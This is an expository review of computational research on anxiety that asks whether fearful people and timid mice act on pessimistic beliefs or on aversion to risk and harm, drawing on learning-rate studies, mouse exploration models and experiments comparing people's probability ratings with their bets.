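A person who hears about a dog bite has to decide how much to change their estimate of the dog's danger. If the dog has always bitten one visitor in ten, one more bite should barely change the estimate, so a low learning rate is best. A high learning rate is better if the dog has recently become ill, because the latest bite then matters more than years of good behaviour. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty noise, or stochasticity, and the second volatility. Someone who can't tell them apart will hold miscalibrated beliefs even if they care about every outcome as much as other people do.

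In 2015, Browning and colleagues had people learn which of two choices was less likely to bring an electric shock. The chances stayed the same in one part of the task and reversed at regular intervals in another, according to *Modeling Trait Anxiety*. People with more trait anxiety adjusted their learning rates less between the two parts.

*Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology* (Gagne, Zika and colleagues, 2020) extended this to patients and to rewards. The study analysed 86 people, including some with major depression or generalised anxiety disorder. Participants chose between two shapes, each showing the size of the shock or payment it might bring. In the stable block, one shape had a 75% chance of producing the outcome. In the volatile block, one shape had an 80% chance, and the shapes swapped roles every 20 trials. Because the size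 of the outcome was always visible, participants had to learn only the probabilities.

Most people learned faster in the volatile block. People with more of the symptoms common to anxiety and depression adjusted their learning speed less, mainly because they learned too little from good outcomes when conditions were changing. This was true for shocks and for money, and a second experiment with 147 people online supported it. Symptoms specific to anxiety had no such effect.

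A low learning rate for good outcomes could prolong a false belief about danger. Suppose a shape's chance of producing a shock has fallen from 80% to 20%, and the next four outcomes are all safe. Someone with a learning rate of 0.3 for good outcomes will lower their estimate from 80% to 19%. Someone with a rate of 0.1 will lower it only to 52% and may go on avoiding a shape that is now fairly safe.

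Later studies have not settled whether anxious people really learn this way. Piray and Daw argue in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* that anxious people mainly have trouble with noise, mistaking bad luck for a real change, so they learn too fast and abandon good options after a single loss. McCoy and Lawson (2025), in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, tested this by varying noise and volatility separately. Participants looked for a coin under one of two cups, and the better cup changed three or seven times in a block. In the first experiment, with 80 people, high noise increased switching after losses more in participants who were more anxious. In a preregistered replication with 160 people, anxiety was instead related to how often people stayed with a cup after winning, and this relationship depended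 on both noise and volatility.

*Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (2026) offers some support for Piray and Daw. People who failed to slow their learning when noise was high tended to have more symptoms of anxiety and depression. In both experiments, people with more of these symptoms also learned faster in general. But according to the paper, some larger studies have failed to replicate the older finding about volatility. The review *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* divides studies into three groups: those in which anxious people have unusual learning rates, those in which they fail to adjust their learning rates, and those that find no relationship.

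Pooling the studies does not resolve the disagreement. *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* (Pike and Robinson, 2022) combined 27 studies with 3,085 participants, 1,242 of them patients. The first analysis averaged the published parameters in the usual way. Patients and controls did not differ reliably in how fast they learned from punishments, but patients had a lower inverse temperature. A low value is hard to interpret because it occurs both in people who choose erratically and in people who care little about any of the outcomes.

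Because the studies had used different tasks and models, Pike and Robinson also used each person's published parameters to simulate that person's choices on five standard tasks, then fitted one set of models to all the simulated choices. This time patients learned more from punishments, by 0.107 standard deviations, and the difference in inverse temperature almost disappeared. Pike and Robinson tentatively conclude that patients learn more from bad outcomes but don't dislike them more, which favours belief over value as the explanation. The confidence interval for the learning difference is extremely narrow, from 0.107 to 0.108, because they simulated so much data. The simulation adds no new patients, and it carries over any errors in the original parameters.

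Faster learning from punishments leads to a lasting false belief only if learning from safe outcomes doesn't speed up too. Suppose the true chance of harm is p, and a person has a learning rate of η_h after harm and η_s after a safe outcome. Their estimate rises after harm and falls after safety, and it settles around the point where the two movements balance:

estimate = p η_h / [p η_h + (1 − p) η_s]

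If p is 20%, η_h is 0.3 and η_s is 0.1, the estimate settles around 0.06/0.14, or 43%, more than twice the true risk. If both rates are 0.3, the estimate varies more but is right on average.

This distinction may explain some of the disagreement between studies, because they use "punishment learning rate" differently. Pike and Robinson use it for how much people learn when something bad happens. In the model for the task with coins and screams, it also covers what people learn when no scream follows. A low rate in that model means people are slow both to raise and to lower their estimate of the danger, so a low rate alone does not make them too pessimistic.

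### Parameters that stand in for one another

The reanalysis in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* showed that a model without risk aversion can make cautious people look like slow learners who repeat their choices. Gagne and Dayan also used simulations to show how this happens. Their simulated people judged options by conditional value at risk (CVaR), at four values of α. Each one chose option A for the first six trials and could then switch to option B. A soon stopped giving rewards. B was unfamiliar, and its estimated payoff of 0.5 was very uncertain.

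| α | Trial on which the simulated person switches to B |
|---|---|
| 1 (no risk aversion) | 10 |
| 0.6 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 12 |
| 0.1 (strong risk aversion) | 13 |

All four learned from A's failures at the same rate. The risk-averse ones waited longer to switch to B because they judged it by its worst plausible payoffs, and B's payoff was more uncertain than A's. A model without risk aversion can explain the delay only as slowness to notice that A had stopped paying or as a tendency to repeat the last choice. When Gagne and Dayan fitted such a model to simulated risk-averse people, they got learning rates that were too low and a habit of repetition that the simulated people did not have.

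In the reanalysis of real choices from 792 people, adding risk aversion to the model improved the fit for about 40% of them, in many cases substantially. Some tendency to repeat choices remained after accounting for risk aversion.

Forgetting can also be mistaken for random choice. Senta, Bishop and Collins (2025), in *Dual process impairments in reinforcement learning and working memory systems*, asked 164 students to learn which of three keys went with each picture, in sets of two to six pictures. Students with more physical symptoms of anxiety did worse. In a model that included working memory, this difference was explained by slower learning and faster forgetting. Senta and colleagues also fitted ten models without working memory to the same choices, and in most of them at least part of the difference showed up as random choice. Students who worried more did not do reliably worse overall,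 so results may also depend on which kind of anxiety a questionnaire measures.

Researchers usually test a model with *parameter recovery*. They simulate choices using known parameters, fit the model to those choices, and check whether the estimates match the original values. A correlation of 1 between the two means the procedure ranks the simulated people perfectly. In the task with coins and screams, the correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.86. Gagne and colleagues reported an average of 0.76 across all parameters and 0.88 for those concerning learning rates, and Gagne and Dayan reported 0.71 for α. Pike and Robinson's method recovered differences in sensitivity less well, and it recovered separate learning rates for reward and punishment poorly in tasks where the two outcomes depended on each other.

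Good recovery shows that a procedure works when the model is true, but it can't show that the model is true, because the simulated people have no traits that the model leaves out. A procedure could perfectly recover the learning rates of people simulated from a model without risk aversion, even if that model misdescribed every risk-averse person.

A parameter that describes a lasting trait should also have *test-retest reliability*, meaning that a person gets a similar score when they repeat the task. The researchers who used coins and screams retested 57 people at least ten days later. Most measures had reliabilities between 0.4 and 0.77, which they considered fair to excellent. The exception was the punishment learning rate, at −0.45, which means that people who scored high the first time tended to score low the second time. A measure with that reliability can't describe a stable way of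 forming beliefs about danger. Low reliability was also a problem in *Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility*, a study of 427 people that linked expectations of change to how anxious people felt at the time, but not to trait anxiety.

So far, people's choices in these tasks don't clearly favour either account. The finding that anxious people give more weight to punishment is better supported than the findings about learning rates, because it held up in a large preregistered sample and its parameters were fairly stable. But the effect is small, has no demonstrated link with anxiety symptoms, and could come from an exaggerated belief. The learning-rate findings would support a belief account if they were consistent, but some studies report that anxious people learn faster and others that they learn more slowly.

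### Asking people what they expect

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking participants what they expect and fitting the learning model to their answers. Kerr, Purves and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Modelling Reveals Slower Safety Learning and Threat Extinction*, did this in a fear-conditioning experiment on a smartphone app. Participants saw two circles. A loud noise followed one of them on nine of its twelve appearances and never followed the other. After a ten-minute break, both circles appeared 18 more times without any noise. Each time a circle appeared, participants rated from one to nine how certain they were that the noise would come. They made no choices through which risk aversion or dislike of the noise could affect the results.

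Among the 145 people in the main analysis, those with more anxiety symptoms were slower to learn that the second circle was safe and that the first had become safe. Both correlations were about −0.2. Anxious people were no quicker to learn that the first circle was dangerous. In a stricter analysis of 88 people who had kept the volume at maximum and noticed which circle went with the noise, the two correlations were about −0.3.

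This learning rate directly affects beliefs. Someone who starts with an estimate of 50% and sees the safe circle five times will put the chance of noise at 8% if their learning rate is 0.3, and at 30% if it is 0.1. The results don't depend entirely on the model, because anxious people also gave the safe circle higher ratings on average. But by the final trial of the first phase, the gap between a person's ratings of the two circles was not reliably related to anxiety. Kerr and colleagues therefore have better evidence that anxious people are slower to recognise safety than that they never recognise it.

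This is the strongest support for a belief account in these tasks, and it fits earlier fear-conditioning research in which anxious patients responded more to safe cues than other people did. But it may not be specific to anxiety. In the main analysis, both correlations came mostly from what anxiety and depression have in common. After the researchers accounted for depression, slow learning about the safe circle was related to anxiety only in the stricter analysis.

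If anxious people are cautious because they learn safety slowly, they should also avoid more in tasks where they must learn how dangerous something is. In *Human approach-avoidance conflict behaviour relates to transdiagnostic psychiatric symptom dimensions*, Sporrer, Melinscak and Bach (2026) tested a first sample of 315 people and then 690 more in an online version of the sleeping-predator task. Participants could leave a safe place to collect a token. Three predators woke at different rates, and participants had to learn from experience which was the most dangerous. The screen always showed how many tokens they would lose if caught, from none to five. Afterwards they estimated how often each predator would have caught them.

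The researchers varied the danger and the potential loss separately to see which one people responded to. Someone who can't tell the predators apart will ignore the differences in danger but still respond to the size of the loss. Choices alone would not distinguish someone who thinks every risk is twice as high as it is from someone who minds every loss twice as much, so the researchers also need the estimates at the end.

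In the first sample, people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression seemed to react more strongly to larger potential losses, as a value account would predict, but this result did not replicate in the second sample. Across both samples, no measure of behaviour explained more than 1% of the variation in these symptoms. Sporrer and colleagues note that earlier studies, including a large clinical one, also found no robust link between anxiety and caution in such tasks. Losing tokens, like losing a small bet, may be too unlike what anxious people fear.

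The strongest relationship was with a different group of symptoms, including compulsions, impulsivity and problem drinking. People who scored high on these overestimated the risk of capture more than others did, yet they went for the token more often and were caught more often. Their choices also depended less on the danger and the size of the loss. Careless participants might produce a similar pattern by choosing at random and giving estimates near the middle of the scale. The researchers excluded about 40% of those who completed the task, and judged from further checks that inattention was unlikely to explain the result. They suspect that these participants were less efficient at turning what they knew into decisions. Someone who saw only the choices might have concluded that these people thought the predators were harmless.

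## Free exploration in mice

The people in those tasks risked losing coins or tokens, or hearing an unpleasant noise. A mouse that approaches a strange object may be risking its life, as far as it knows. Researchers can't ask a mouse what it expects, but they can film how close it goes, how often it returns and how long it stays.

### Cautious and confident approaches

In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) let mice explore an open arena 60 centimetres square. After two days, the researchers taped a harmless toy near one corner and filmed each mouse for 25 minutes a day on at least four more days. Nothing attacked the mice, and the toy never brought them food.

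An approach began when a mouse's nose or tail came within 7 centimetres of the toy. It counted as cautious if the mouse kept its tail behind it, so that its nose was always closer to the toy, and as confident if the tail was closer at some point. All 26 mice began cautiously. Some became confident during the first day, while others never did. Differences between the mice lasted into the second day, and the time a mouse spent near the toy on the first day correlated at 0.87 with the time it spent there on the second. Time near the toy did not correlate reliably with time spent in the same corner before the toy was added, so the mice differed in how they responded to the toy and not just in how much they liked that corner.

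In *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, Shen and Dayan (2025) reanalysed these films to find out whether timid mice expect more danger or are more averse to risk. They first sorted the animals into three groups.

| Group | Number of mice | Early behaviour | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave | 12 | Cautious | Confident, with frequent visits that later became rarer |
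| Intermediate | 5 | Cautious | Confident, with no later decline |
| Timid | 9 | Cautious | Still cautious, often with fewer visits |

A simulated mouse moves between a toy, where it can stay for two, three or four turns, and a "nest", which means anywhere away from the toy. While at the toy, it accounts for the risk that a predator will detect it and that it will fail to escape. It learns more about the toy if it approaches confidently, but is then less likely to escape.

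The mouse starts with a *hazard prior*, a belief about how likely a predator is to detect it during a visit of a given length. If θ₂, θ₃ and θ₄ are the extra chances of detection on the second, third and fourth turns, the chance of detection during a visit of τ turns is

h(τ) = 1 − (1 − θ₂) × … × (1 − θ_τ).

Longer visits therefore always seem at least as dangerous as shorter ones. The mouse is uncertain about each θ and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which here works like counting detections and visits. With a flexible prior for θ₂, worth one detection in four imaginary visits, its estimate starts at 25% and falls to 1/14, or 7%, after ten visits without a detection. With an inflexible prior, worth ten detections in 40 visits, the estimate also starts at 25%, but the same ten visits lower it only to 10/50, or 20%.

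An exploration bonus, which represents curiosity, motivates the mouse to approach the toy. The bonus shrinks while the mouse is at the toy and recovers at a steady rate as the mouse forgets or as the toy might have changed. The mouse sets out when the bonus outweighs the risk. It judges its prospects by nested CVaR, so a mouse with a smaller α is more cautious.

### Leaving too soon to learn

In the fitted models, brave and timid mice began with similar beliefs about the shortest visits. The average prior for θ₂ was 22% in brave mice and 28% in timid ones. Timid mice had less flexible priors, expected more danger from longer visits and had lower values of α.

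Such a mouse can stay afraid of a harmless toy. Suppose, for example, that the two mice with priors of 25% both believe that a third turn adds a 30% chance of detection. Each initially estimates the danger of a three-turn visit at 1 − 0.75 × 0.7, or about 48%. After ten uneventful two-turn visits, the flexible mouse puts it at 35% and the inflexible mouse at 44%. If 35% is low enough for the flexible mouse to risk a third turn, it will discover that nothing happens then either, and its 30% estimate will start to fall too. The inflexible mouse keeps leaving after two turns, so its visits never test its belief about the third.

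Meanwhile, the mouse's curiosity is declining, so it visits less often and gathers even the evidence about short visits more slowly. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring. Their model predicts that even the most timid mice would eventually approach confidently, because every visit is uneventful, but that this could take a very long time. The experiment was too short to test this prediction.

Akiti and colleagues had proposed a different model with a similar trap. Their simulated mouse starts with a predicted level of threat for any new object, which is higher for more striking objects. As the mouse learns, the threat it predicts near the object first rises and then falls. If the prediction crosses a threshold while rising, the mouse stops approaching and never finds out that the prediction was wrong.

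They also found that this signal likely comes from dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Mice that released more dopamine there spent less time near the toy, and mice approached confidently more often after the researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply the region. But the "threat" in their model is a single number, which could be high because an attack seems likely or because it would be terrible. Shen and Dayan suggest that the dopamine might set either the hazard prior or how bad an attack would be, so the brain recordings don't show whether timidity comes from beliefs or values.

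Even if a pessimistic prior causes the behavior, the prior might not be miscalibrated in general. A mouse that expects danger from a rubber dog toy is wrong about that toy, but its expectation might be accurate for strange objects on average in the places where mice evolved. Shen and Dayan cite research in which fish from waters with many predators kept further away when they inspected a possible threat.

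### Two explanations for every mouse

For each mouse, the fitting procedure kept many parameter combinations that reproduced the animal's behaviour. In every animal, a smaller α, which means greater risk aversion, went with a more optimistic prior. The same behaviour could therefore come from a mouse that is very averse to risk and expects little danger, or from one that is less averse and expects more.

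Caution and pessimism can explain the same behavior here, as they can in human choices. Learning didn't distinguish them, even though experience gradually outweighs a prior and doesn't change an attitude to risk. A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why. It compares a pessimistic mouse with no risk aversion, whose prior is equivalent to 12 detections in 40 visits, with a risk-averse mouse with an α of 0.5, whose prior is equivalent to 6 detections in 40 visits. CVaR at 0.5 doubles the weight of a small risk.

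| Uneventful visits so far | Pessimistic mouse believes, and acts on | Risk-averse mouse believes | Risk-averse mouse acts as if the risk were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| 20 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 80 | 10% | 5% | 10% |

The two mice behave identically after any number of safe visits. Both eventually lose their fear, because doubling a risk that has shrunk to zero still gives zero. A completely safe arena is therefore a poor place to tell them apart.

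Shen and Dayan confirmed the problem by fitting the model to simulated mice whose parameters they knew. The average estimates of the exploration bonus and its refill rate were close to the true values, but the estimates of α and of the expected danger of a two-turn visit were less accurate than if they had given every mouse the group average. They could recover how flexible the two-turn prior was, which fits the calculation above, where the two mice match only because they learn at the same speed. So the finding that timid mice had inflexible priors is more secure than the finding that they were averse to risk.

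A second group of nine mice shows how the ambiguity can mislead. These mice had spent half an hour a day with the toy in their home cages for several days before they encountered it in the arena. Eight of the nine behaved like brave mice. Familiarity should have changed their beliefs about the toy, and their fitted hazard priors were lower and more certain than those of the brave mice in the main experiment. But their fitted α was also significantly higher, as if meeting a toy in advance had made them less averse to risk in general. Shen and Dayan call this surprising if α is a stable trait, and say they can't tell whether the difference is real. Part of a change in belief may have appeared in the fit as a change in α.

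### Why the better fit doesn't settle it

Shen and Dayan also tested each explanation alone. With α fixed at 1, so that no mouse was averse to risk, the model fitted the full range of behaviour equally well by varying only the hazard priors. It did not when every mouse had the same prior and only α varied. They report these results but don't show the fits.

This result is weaker evidence for belief than it looks, because the hazard prior is more flexible than risk aversion. It has six adjustable parameters, a mean and a spread for each of the three turns, while risk aversion has only one. The researchers had reduced each mouse's behaviour to four or five measurements, such as when it became confident and how long its visits lasted. An explanation with six parameters has a good chance of matching so few measurements even if it is false.

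Some mice went from cautious two-turn visits to confident three-turn visits and never stayed for four. In the model, such a mouse must believe that the fourth turn is especially dangerous. Lowering α can't produce this behaviour, because it makes a mouse more cautious about every turn. Lowering α for a mouse that would otherwise end up making four-turn visits first delays the change to confident visits and then prevents it, which turns a brave mouse into a timid one. Risk aversion alone therefore can't explain the mice that stop at three turns, but it could still explain the timid ones.

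Shen and Dayan did not vary how bad capture would be for different mice, so they did not test a third explanation, that the mice behave differently because capture would be worse for some than for others. In the calculation above, a mouse with the optimistic prior and no risk aversion would behave just like the other two if capture were twice as bad for it. The study therefore compares a belief with an attitude to risk, and provides little evidence about differences in value.

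### Experiments that might separate them

A hazard prior concerns only uncertainty that experience can reduce. CVaR also applies to chance, which remains after a mouse has learned everything it can. Shen and Dayan point out that risk aversion should therefore still affect behaviour once learning is complete. The calculation suggests that this effect would be visible only if some danger remained.

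Suppose a harmless but frightening puff of air hits the mice at random on 5% of visits. After 1,000 visits and 50 puffs, the pessimistic mouse puts the risk at 62/1,040, or 6.0%, and acts on that figure. The risk-averse mouse puts it at 56/1,040, or 5.4%, but acts as if it were 10.8%. Their beliefs are now almost the same, but the risk-averse mouse should visit less often. A mouse that minds the puff twice as much would also visit less often. This experiment would therefore distinguish a pessimistic prior from the other two explanations, but not those two from each other.

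Forcing mice to stay near the toy would be less informative, although the model predicts that they would learn faster and approach confidently sooner. In a safe arena, 80 forced visits would calm the pessimistic mouse and the risk-averse mouse equally, so a timid mouse's recovery would not show that it had been too pessimistic.

In any case, one environment may not be enough to separate a mouse's hazard prior from its α. Shen and Dayan told a reviewer that they had expected this experiment to do so, because the mice's uncertainty should have shrunk as the toy became familiar. They now think it is hard to prove to an animal that a single environment will never change, and propose testing the same animals in a series of environments. A mouse's hazard prior might differ between environments, while its α should stay the same. But α might not stay the same either, since some marmosets in a study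 they cite were averse to risk in one context but not in another.

The test also depends on what kind of risk aversion an animal has. Rigter and colleagues apply CVaR to both kinds of uncertainty together, as Shen and Dayan do. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies it only to uncertainty about how the world works. Such an agent lists the worlds it might be in, works out its average result in each, and considers only the worst of those averages. As it learns which world it is in, the list shrinks and its caution disappears. In the air-puff experiment, a mouse like this would eventually behave like the pessimistic one, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it had never been averse to risk.

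With people, the balloon task may be a better starting point, because a balloon can burst by chance even when the player knows the odds. Sui and colleagues simulated players who faced five identical balloons in a row and had to learn the chance of bursting, which was the same for every pump. The players' priors and their values of α both affected how they explored. Many more balloons of the same kind would give players time to learn the true chance, so any remaining difference in caution would be harder to attribute to their priors. Sui and colleagues planned to fit their model to human choices next.

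The mouse results come from one kind of task, in which each animal met one harmless toy. Averaging behaviour over long phases also removed much of the minute-to-minute detail. The model doesn't always fit even the averages, because a few mice made shorter visits later on, while visits in the model can only grow longer. Seventeen of the 26 mice had undergone sham brain surgery, because Akiti and colleagues had used them as controls for the animals with destroyed neurons. Shen and Dayan also accept that a mouse may not calculate probabilities at all and could instead follow ready-made rules that produce the same behaviour.

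"Timid" here describes how a mouse approached a toy, and no mouse had anything like an anxiety diagnosis. After a reviewer objected, Shen and Dayan removed a comparison with anxiety and depression from their abstract, and they now describe the brave mice as only "potentially" less averse to risk. They still think separating extreme priors from extreme risk aversion could matter for treatment. Mahajan and Seymour list the two as different mechanisms, linking risk aversion to timidity and priors to fear of new things. But a mouse that hangs back from a new toy could be showing either.

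## What fearful people say and what they bet

Unlike mice, people can say how likely they think a feared event is. Accurate answers would remove much of the ambiguity about whether a choice reflects beliefs or values. Most researchers ask for ratings from 0 to 100. A few have also offered fearful people money for correct predictions, and those predictions appear much less pessimistic than the ratings.

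### Ratings of likelihood and cost

In *Evaluating Perceived Probability of Threat-Relevant Outcomes and Temporal Orientation in Flying Phobia*, Mavromoustakos, Clark and Rock (2016) asked 60 people who were very anxious about flying and 55 who were not to imagine eight bad events on flights, such as a collision with another plane five minutes after take-off, and rate how probable each was. The average rating was 42.5% in the anxious group and 13.1% in the other. People who gave higher ratings also reported more anxiety about flying.

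These ratings are hard to take as literal beliefs. The events included crashes and engine failures, yet 45 of the 60 anxious people had flown in the past year, as had 47 of the other 55. Few people who seriously gave such events a 42% chance, or even 13%, would have boarded.

Fearful people also seem to know the statistics. Mavromoustakos and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with and without a flying phobia gave equivalent estimates of figures such as the number of deaths in airline accidents. The two groups may differ only when asked about their own flight. Mavromoustakos and colleagues also cite a study in which patients with generalised anxiety disorder rated bad events as more likely than other people did, but only if the events would happen to the patients themselves. Someone can consistently believe that they are unluckier than average, but this belief is odder when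 it concerns a plane crash, because everyone else on board would have to be just as unlucky.

Other researchers ask separately how likely an event is and how bad it would be, which should separate belief from value. White, McManus and Ehlers (2008), in *An investigation of whether patients with post-traumatic stress disorder overestimate the probability*, did this with 43 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), 29 patients with other anxiety disorders and 35 non-patients. The PTSD patients rated traumatic events as both more likely and worse than the non-patients did. For another trauma of the kind they had suffered, their average ratings were 37 out of 100 for likelihood and 84 for badness. The patients with other anxiety disorders rated traumatic events in general at 24 and 78, and only the difference in likelihood between the two patient groups was statistically reliable.

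White and colleagues call the higher ratings overestimates, but they compared patients' ratings with other people's ratings, not with how often the events happen. Someone who has been assaulted may live or work where assaults are common, so a higher estimate could be partly right. The study did exclude patients who were still in serious danger because of their trauma.

In social anxiety, ratings of how bad an outcome would be seem to matter more than ratings of how likely it is. Crişan, Vulturar and colleagues (2016), in *Reactivity to Social Stress in Subclinical Social Anxiety*, had students with raised social anxiety give a speech to a panel of three. The students then rated how likely the panel was to judge them badly and how bad that would be. Symptoms correlated at 0.47 with badness ratings and at 0.30 with likelihood ratings. Ito, Kobayashi and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction Effects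 of Behavioral Inhibition System/Behavioral Activation System and Cost/Probability Biases*, found that badness ratings predicted fear and avoidance of social events in 76 students. Likelihood ratings did not reliably improve the prediction once badness was included.

These results are weaker evidence for a difference in value than they look. The two kinds of rating correlated at 0.56 in the first study and 0.52 in the second. If both partly measure a general dread of the event, whichever measures it with less error will look like the cause. Ito and colleagues' cost question is also unclear. Participants rated how far thoughts such as being rejected by a friend applied to each situation, which is not obviously a rating of how bad rejection would be.

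### What a spider might do

Asking only about harm can miss what people fear. De Jong and Peters (2007), in *Contamination vs. Harm-Relevant outcome expectancies and covariation bias in spider phobia*, showed slides of spiders, pit bulls, maggots and rabbits to 25 people who feared spiders and 24 who did not. After each slide, participants randomly received an electric shock, a sip of a nasty-tasting drink or nothing. The fearful people expected the drink after spiders, while the others expected the shock. By the end, neither group misjudged how often each outcome had followed the spiders, so experience had corrected the expectation.

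Disgust can therefore be part of a belief or part of a value. Expecting a foul drink after a picture of a spider is a false belief about the experiment. Finding spiders revolting is a value rather than a mistake, and it could keep someone out of the cellar even if they knew every spider there was harmless.

How much harm a person expects from spiders also depends on how likely they think they are to meet one. Aue and Hoeppli, in *Evidence For an Encounter Expectancy Bias in Fear of Spiders*, tested this belief in 18 women who feared spiders and 17 who did not. The women saw how often two forest officials had each met a spider, snake or bird at some spot, for example on two of nine visits for one official and none of nine for the other. They then had four seconds to rate their own chance of meeting the animal there. The true frequencies were the same for all three animals, but the fearful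 women's ratings averaged 55% for spiders, 41% for snakes and 44% for birds.

The fearful women's bias was strongest when the officials had met the animal on fewer than half of their visits. This suggests that stating the odds in an experiment does not guarantee that a fearful person will use them. But Aue and Hoeppli chose the four-second limit to prevent calculation and capture gut feelings, so the same women might have answered differently with more time.

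### Betting on the spider

Elsey (2020), in *Fighting against fear*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam, compared such ratings with predictions that could win money. In the first experiment, 145 students with a high or low fear of spiders, heights or needles imagined facing the feared thing and rated the chance of six outcomes. They then predicted how many of 50 phobic patients would experience each outcome in an upcoming study, with €50 for the most accurate predictions. The students didn't know that the patient study was fictitious. The table gives the median answers for five of the outcomes, with the predictions converted to percentages.

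| Outcome | Rating for oneself, high fear | Rating for oneself, low fear | Prediction for patients, high fear | Prediction for patients, low fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The spider jumps on the person | 40.5 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| The person can't get the spider off | 32 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| The needle does physical harm | 40 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| The ladder breaks | 16 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Facing the spider feels absolutely terrible | 70.5 | 0 | 87 | 93 |

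The fearful students rated every outcome as much more likely to happen to them than the other students rated it for themselves. The two groups made mostly similar predictions about patients, although students afraid of heights still expected more broken ladders. Both groups also agreed that most phobic patients would feel terrible.

The weakness is that the students gave ratings about themselves but predictions about other people. Like the patients with generalised anxiety, the fearful students may have thought that spiders were a danger mainly to themselves. Elsey therefore ran two more experiments in which women bet on what would happen to themselves.

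Each woman was told that she would enter an enclosure barefoot, stand next to a large spider under a transparent cover and, once the cover came off, touch the spider with a brush. She rated the chance of five outcomes, such as the spider running onto her feet. She then divided €100 between two bets, one that the outcome she had rated most likely would happen and one that it would not, knowing that one participant would receive the amount she had bet correctly. Nobody actually had to touch the spider. The first of these experiments had 49 participants, 25 of whom had a high fear of spiders. All of them rated and bet once in another room and again beside the spider. The second had 48 women with a high fear, about half of whom rated and bet in another room and the rest beside the spider.

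The fearful women gave much higher ratings than the women with low fear, both near the spider and away from it, but the two groups' bets differed much less. In the other room, the fearful women bet slightly more on the feared outcome. Beside the spider, the difference in bets was not reliable, even among women who went there without having rated or bet before. This is evidence against some therapists' suggestion that phobic people stop judging the odds accurately when they are close to what they fear, which would have made the bets differ most beside the spider.

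*Reality Cheque* (Gangadien, Schrijver and colleagues, 2025), a later version of this work, reports experiments with 49 and 47 participants, which seem to be the two spider experiments from the thesis, and a new one with 75. In the new experiment, women could not anchor their bets to earlier ratings, and the difference between the groups' bets disappeared. This suggests that some fearful participants in the earlier experiments bet more on the feared outcome than they otherwise would have, perhaps to stay consistent with the ratings they had just given.

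### How much a bet reveals

These bets are a blunter instrument than they seem. Suppose a woman believes that the spider has a probability p of running onto her feet, and puts x euros on that outcome. Her expected winnings are

p x + (1 − p)(100 − x).

If p is 0.4, her average winnings are 60 − 0.2x, so she does best by betting nothing on the outcome. If p is 0.05, they are 95 − 0.9x, and again she should bet nothing. Two women who care only about their average winnings would therefore place the same bet even if one thought the risk was eight times as high as the other did. The amount bet on the outcome equals the believed probability only for a person whose utility is the logarithm of the money won.

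A quadratic scoring rule would avoid this problem. The experimenter could ask for a probability r and pay €100 minus a penalty. The penalty would be €100 × (1 − r)² if the outcome happened and €100 × r² if it did not. Someone who believes the chance is 40% would expect €76 for saying 40% and €60 for saying zero, so a person who cares about average winnings does best by answering honestly.

The bets are still evidence that the women did not hold extreme beliefs. A woman who thought the feared outcome was more likely than not should have bet most or all of her money on it. These bets also had an advantage over bets about a husband's illness or a dangerous day, because the winner received the money only after the whole experiment was over, when a hundred euros was probably worth the same to her whether or not a spider had run over her feet.

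Elsey puts some weight on correlations between individual women's answers. Away from the spider, ratings and bets correlated at 0.53 among the women with low fear, which suggests that their bets reflected degrees of belief. Among the fearful women, the correlation was only 0.19, and their ratings were more closely related to how tense, anxious and scared they felt (0.33 away from the spider and 0.45 beside it). But the fearful women's bets also varied less, which limits how strongly they could correlate with anything, and the uncertainty ranges for the two correlations between ratings and bets overlap. The evidence that the fearful women's ratings were linked to emotion is therefore stronger than the evidence that they weren't linked to bets.

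Gangadien and colleagues used bets on neutral matters to check whether fearful people bet differently in general, for instance by spreading their money more cautiously. The two groups used comparable strategies, which is good evidence against a general difference in hedging. This check doesn't make the bets more sensitive to differences in belief, because a payment rule that hides those differences would hide them in both groups.

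Money doesn't always bring out accurate beliefs either. In five experiments with 1,714 people, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues found that participants were worse at recognising a pattern if it meant a possible shock or loss, which suggests wishful thinking. Larger rewards for accuracy reduced this effect only when more effort could make the pattern clearer. A fearful woman who bets against the spider running onto her feet might also be thinking wishfully, but that would not explain why she had just rated the same outcome as likely.

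### Danger and distress

The bets in the two spider experiments were not about how the women would feel. In *Expectations of objective threats and aversive feelings in specific fears*, Elsey and Kindt (2021) report five online experiments with 560 people. They asked about both objective threats, such as a spider biting, and subjective ones, such as being so scared that it feels terrible.

The first experiment repeated the comparison between oneself and 50 phobic patients, this time with needles, with similar results. In the other four, all the participants were afraid of spiders, needles or snakes and rated their own chances on the same scale. The researchers told a random half to ask themselves before each answer whether they would bet money on the event happening, though no money was at stake.

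This small instruction lowered the ratings of objective threats. In the two spider experiments, a randomly chosen person without the instruction gave a higher rating than a randomly chosen person with it about 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For subjective threats, the figure was about 55%. The needle experiment showed the same contrast. The snake experiment's results were in the same direction, but with only 55 participants they were inconclusive.

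Because both groups used the same scale and nobody divided any money, the result can't come from the payment rule in the earlier experiments. It could come partly from demand, meaning that participants guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. Telling people to think about what would happen "in reality" is an obvious hint that their first answer was unrealistic. But that hint should have lowered the distress ratings too, unless people already thought those were realistic, as Elsey and Kindt conclude.

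People who stand by a forecast of distress may still be wrong about how bad it will be, as patients with panic disorder often are. The experiments show only that people were more confident in their forecasts of distress than in their forecasts of bites and jumps.

Elsey and Kindt also asked which would be worse, the danger or how the situation would make the person feel. Among fearful participants, 90% chose the feeling in the first experiment, 95% and 89% in the two spider experiments, 82% in the second needle experiment and 75% in the snake experiment. This would be expected if most of them were like the person in the original example who knows the odds and stays home because of the distress.

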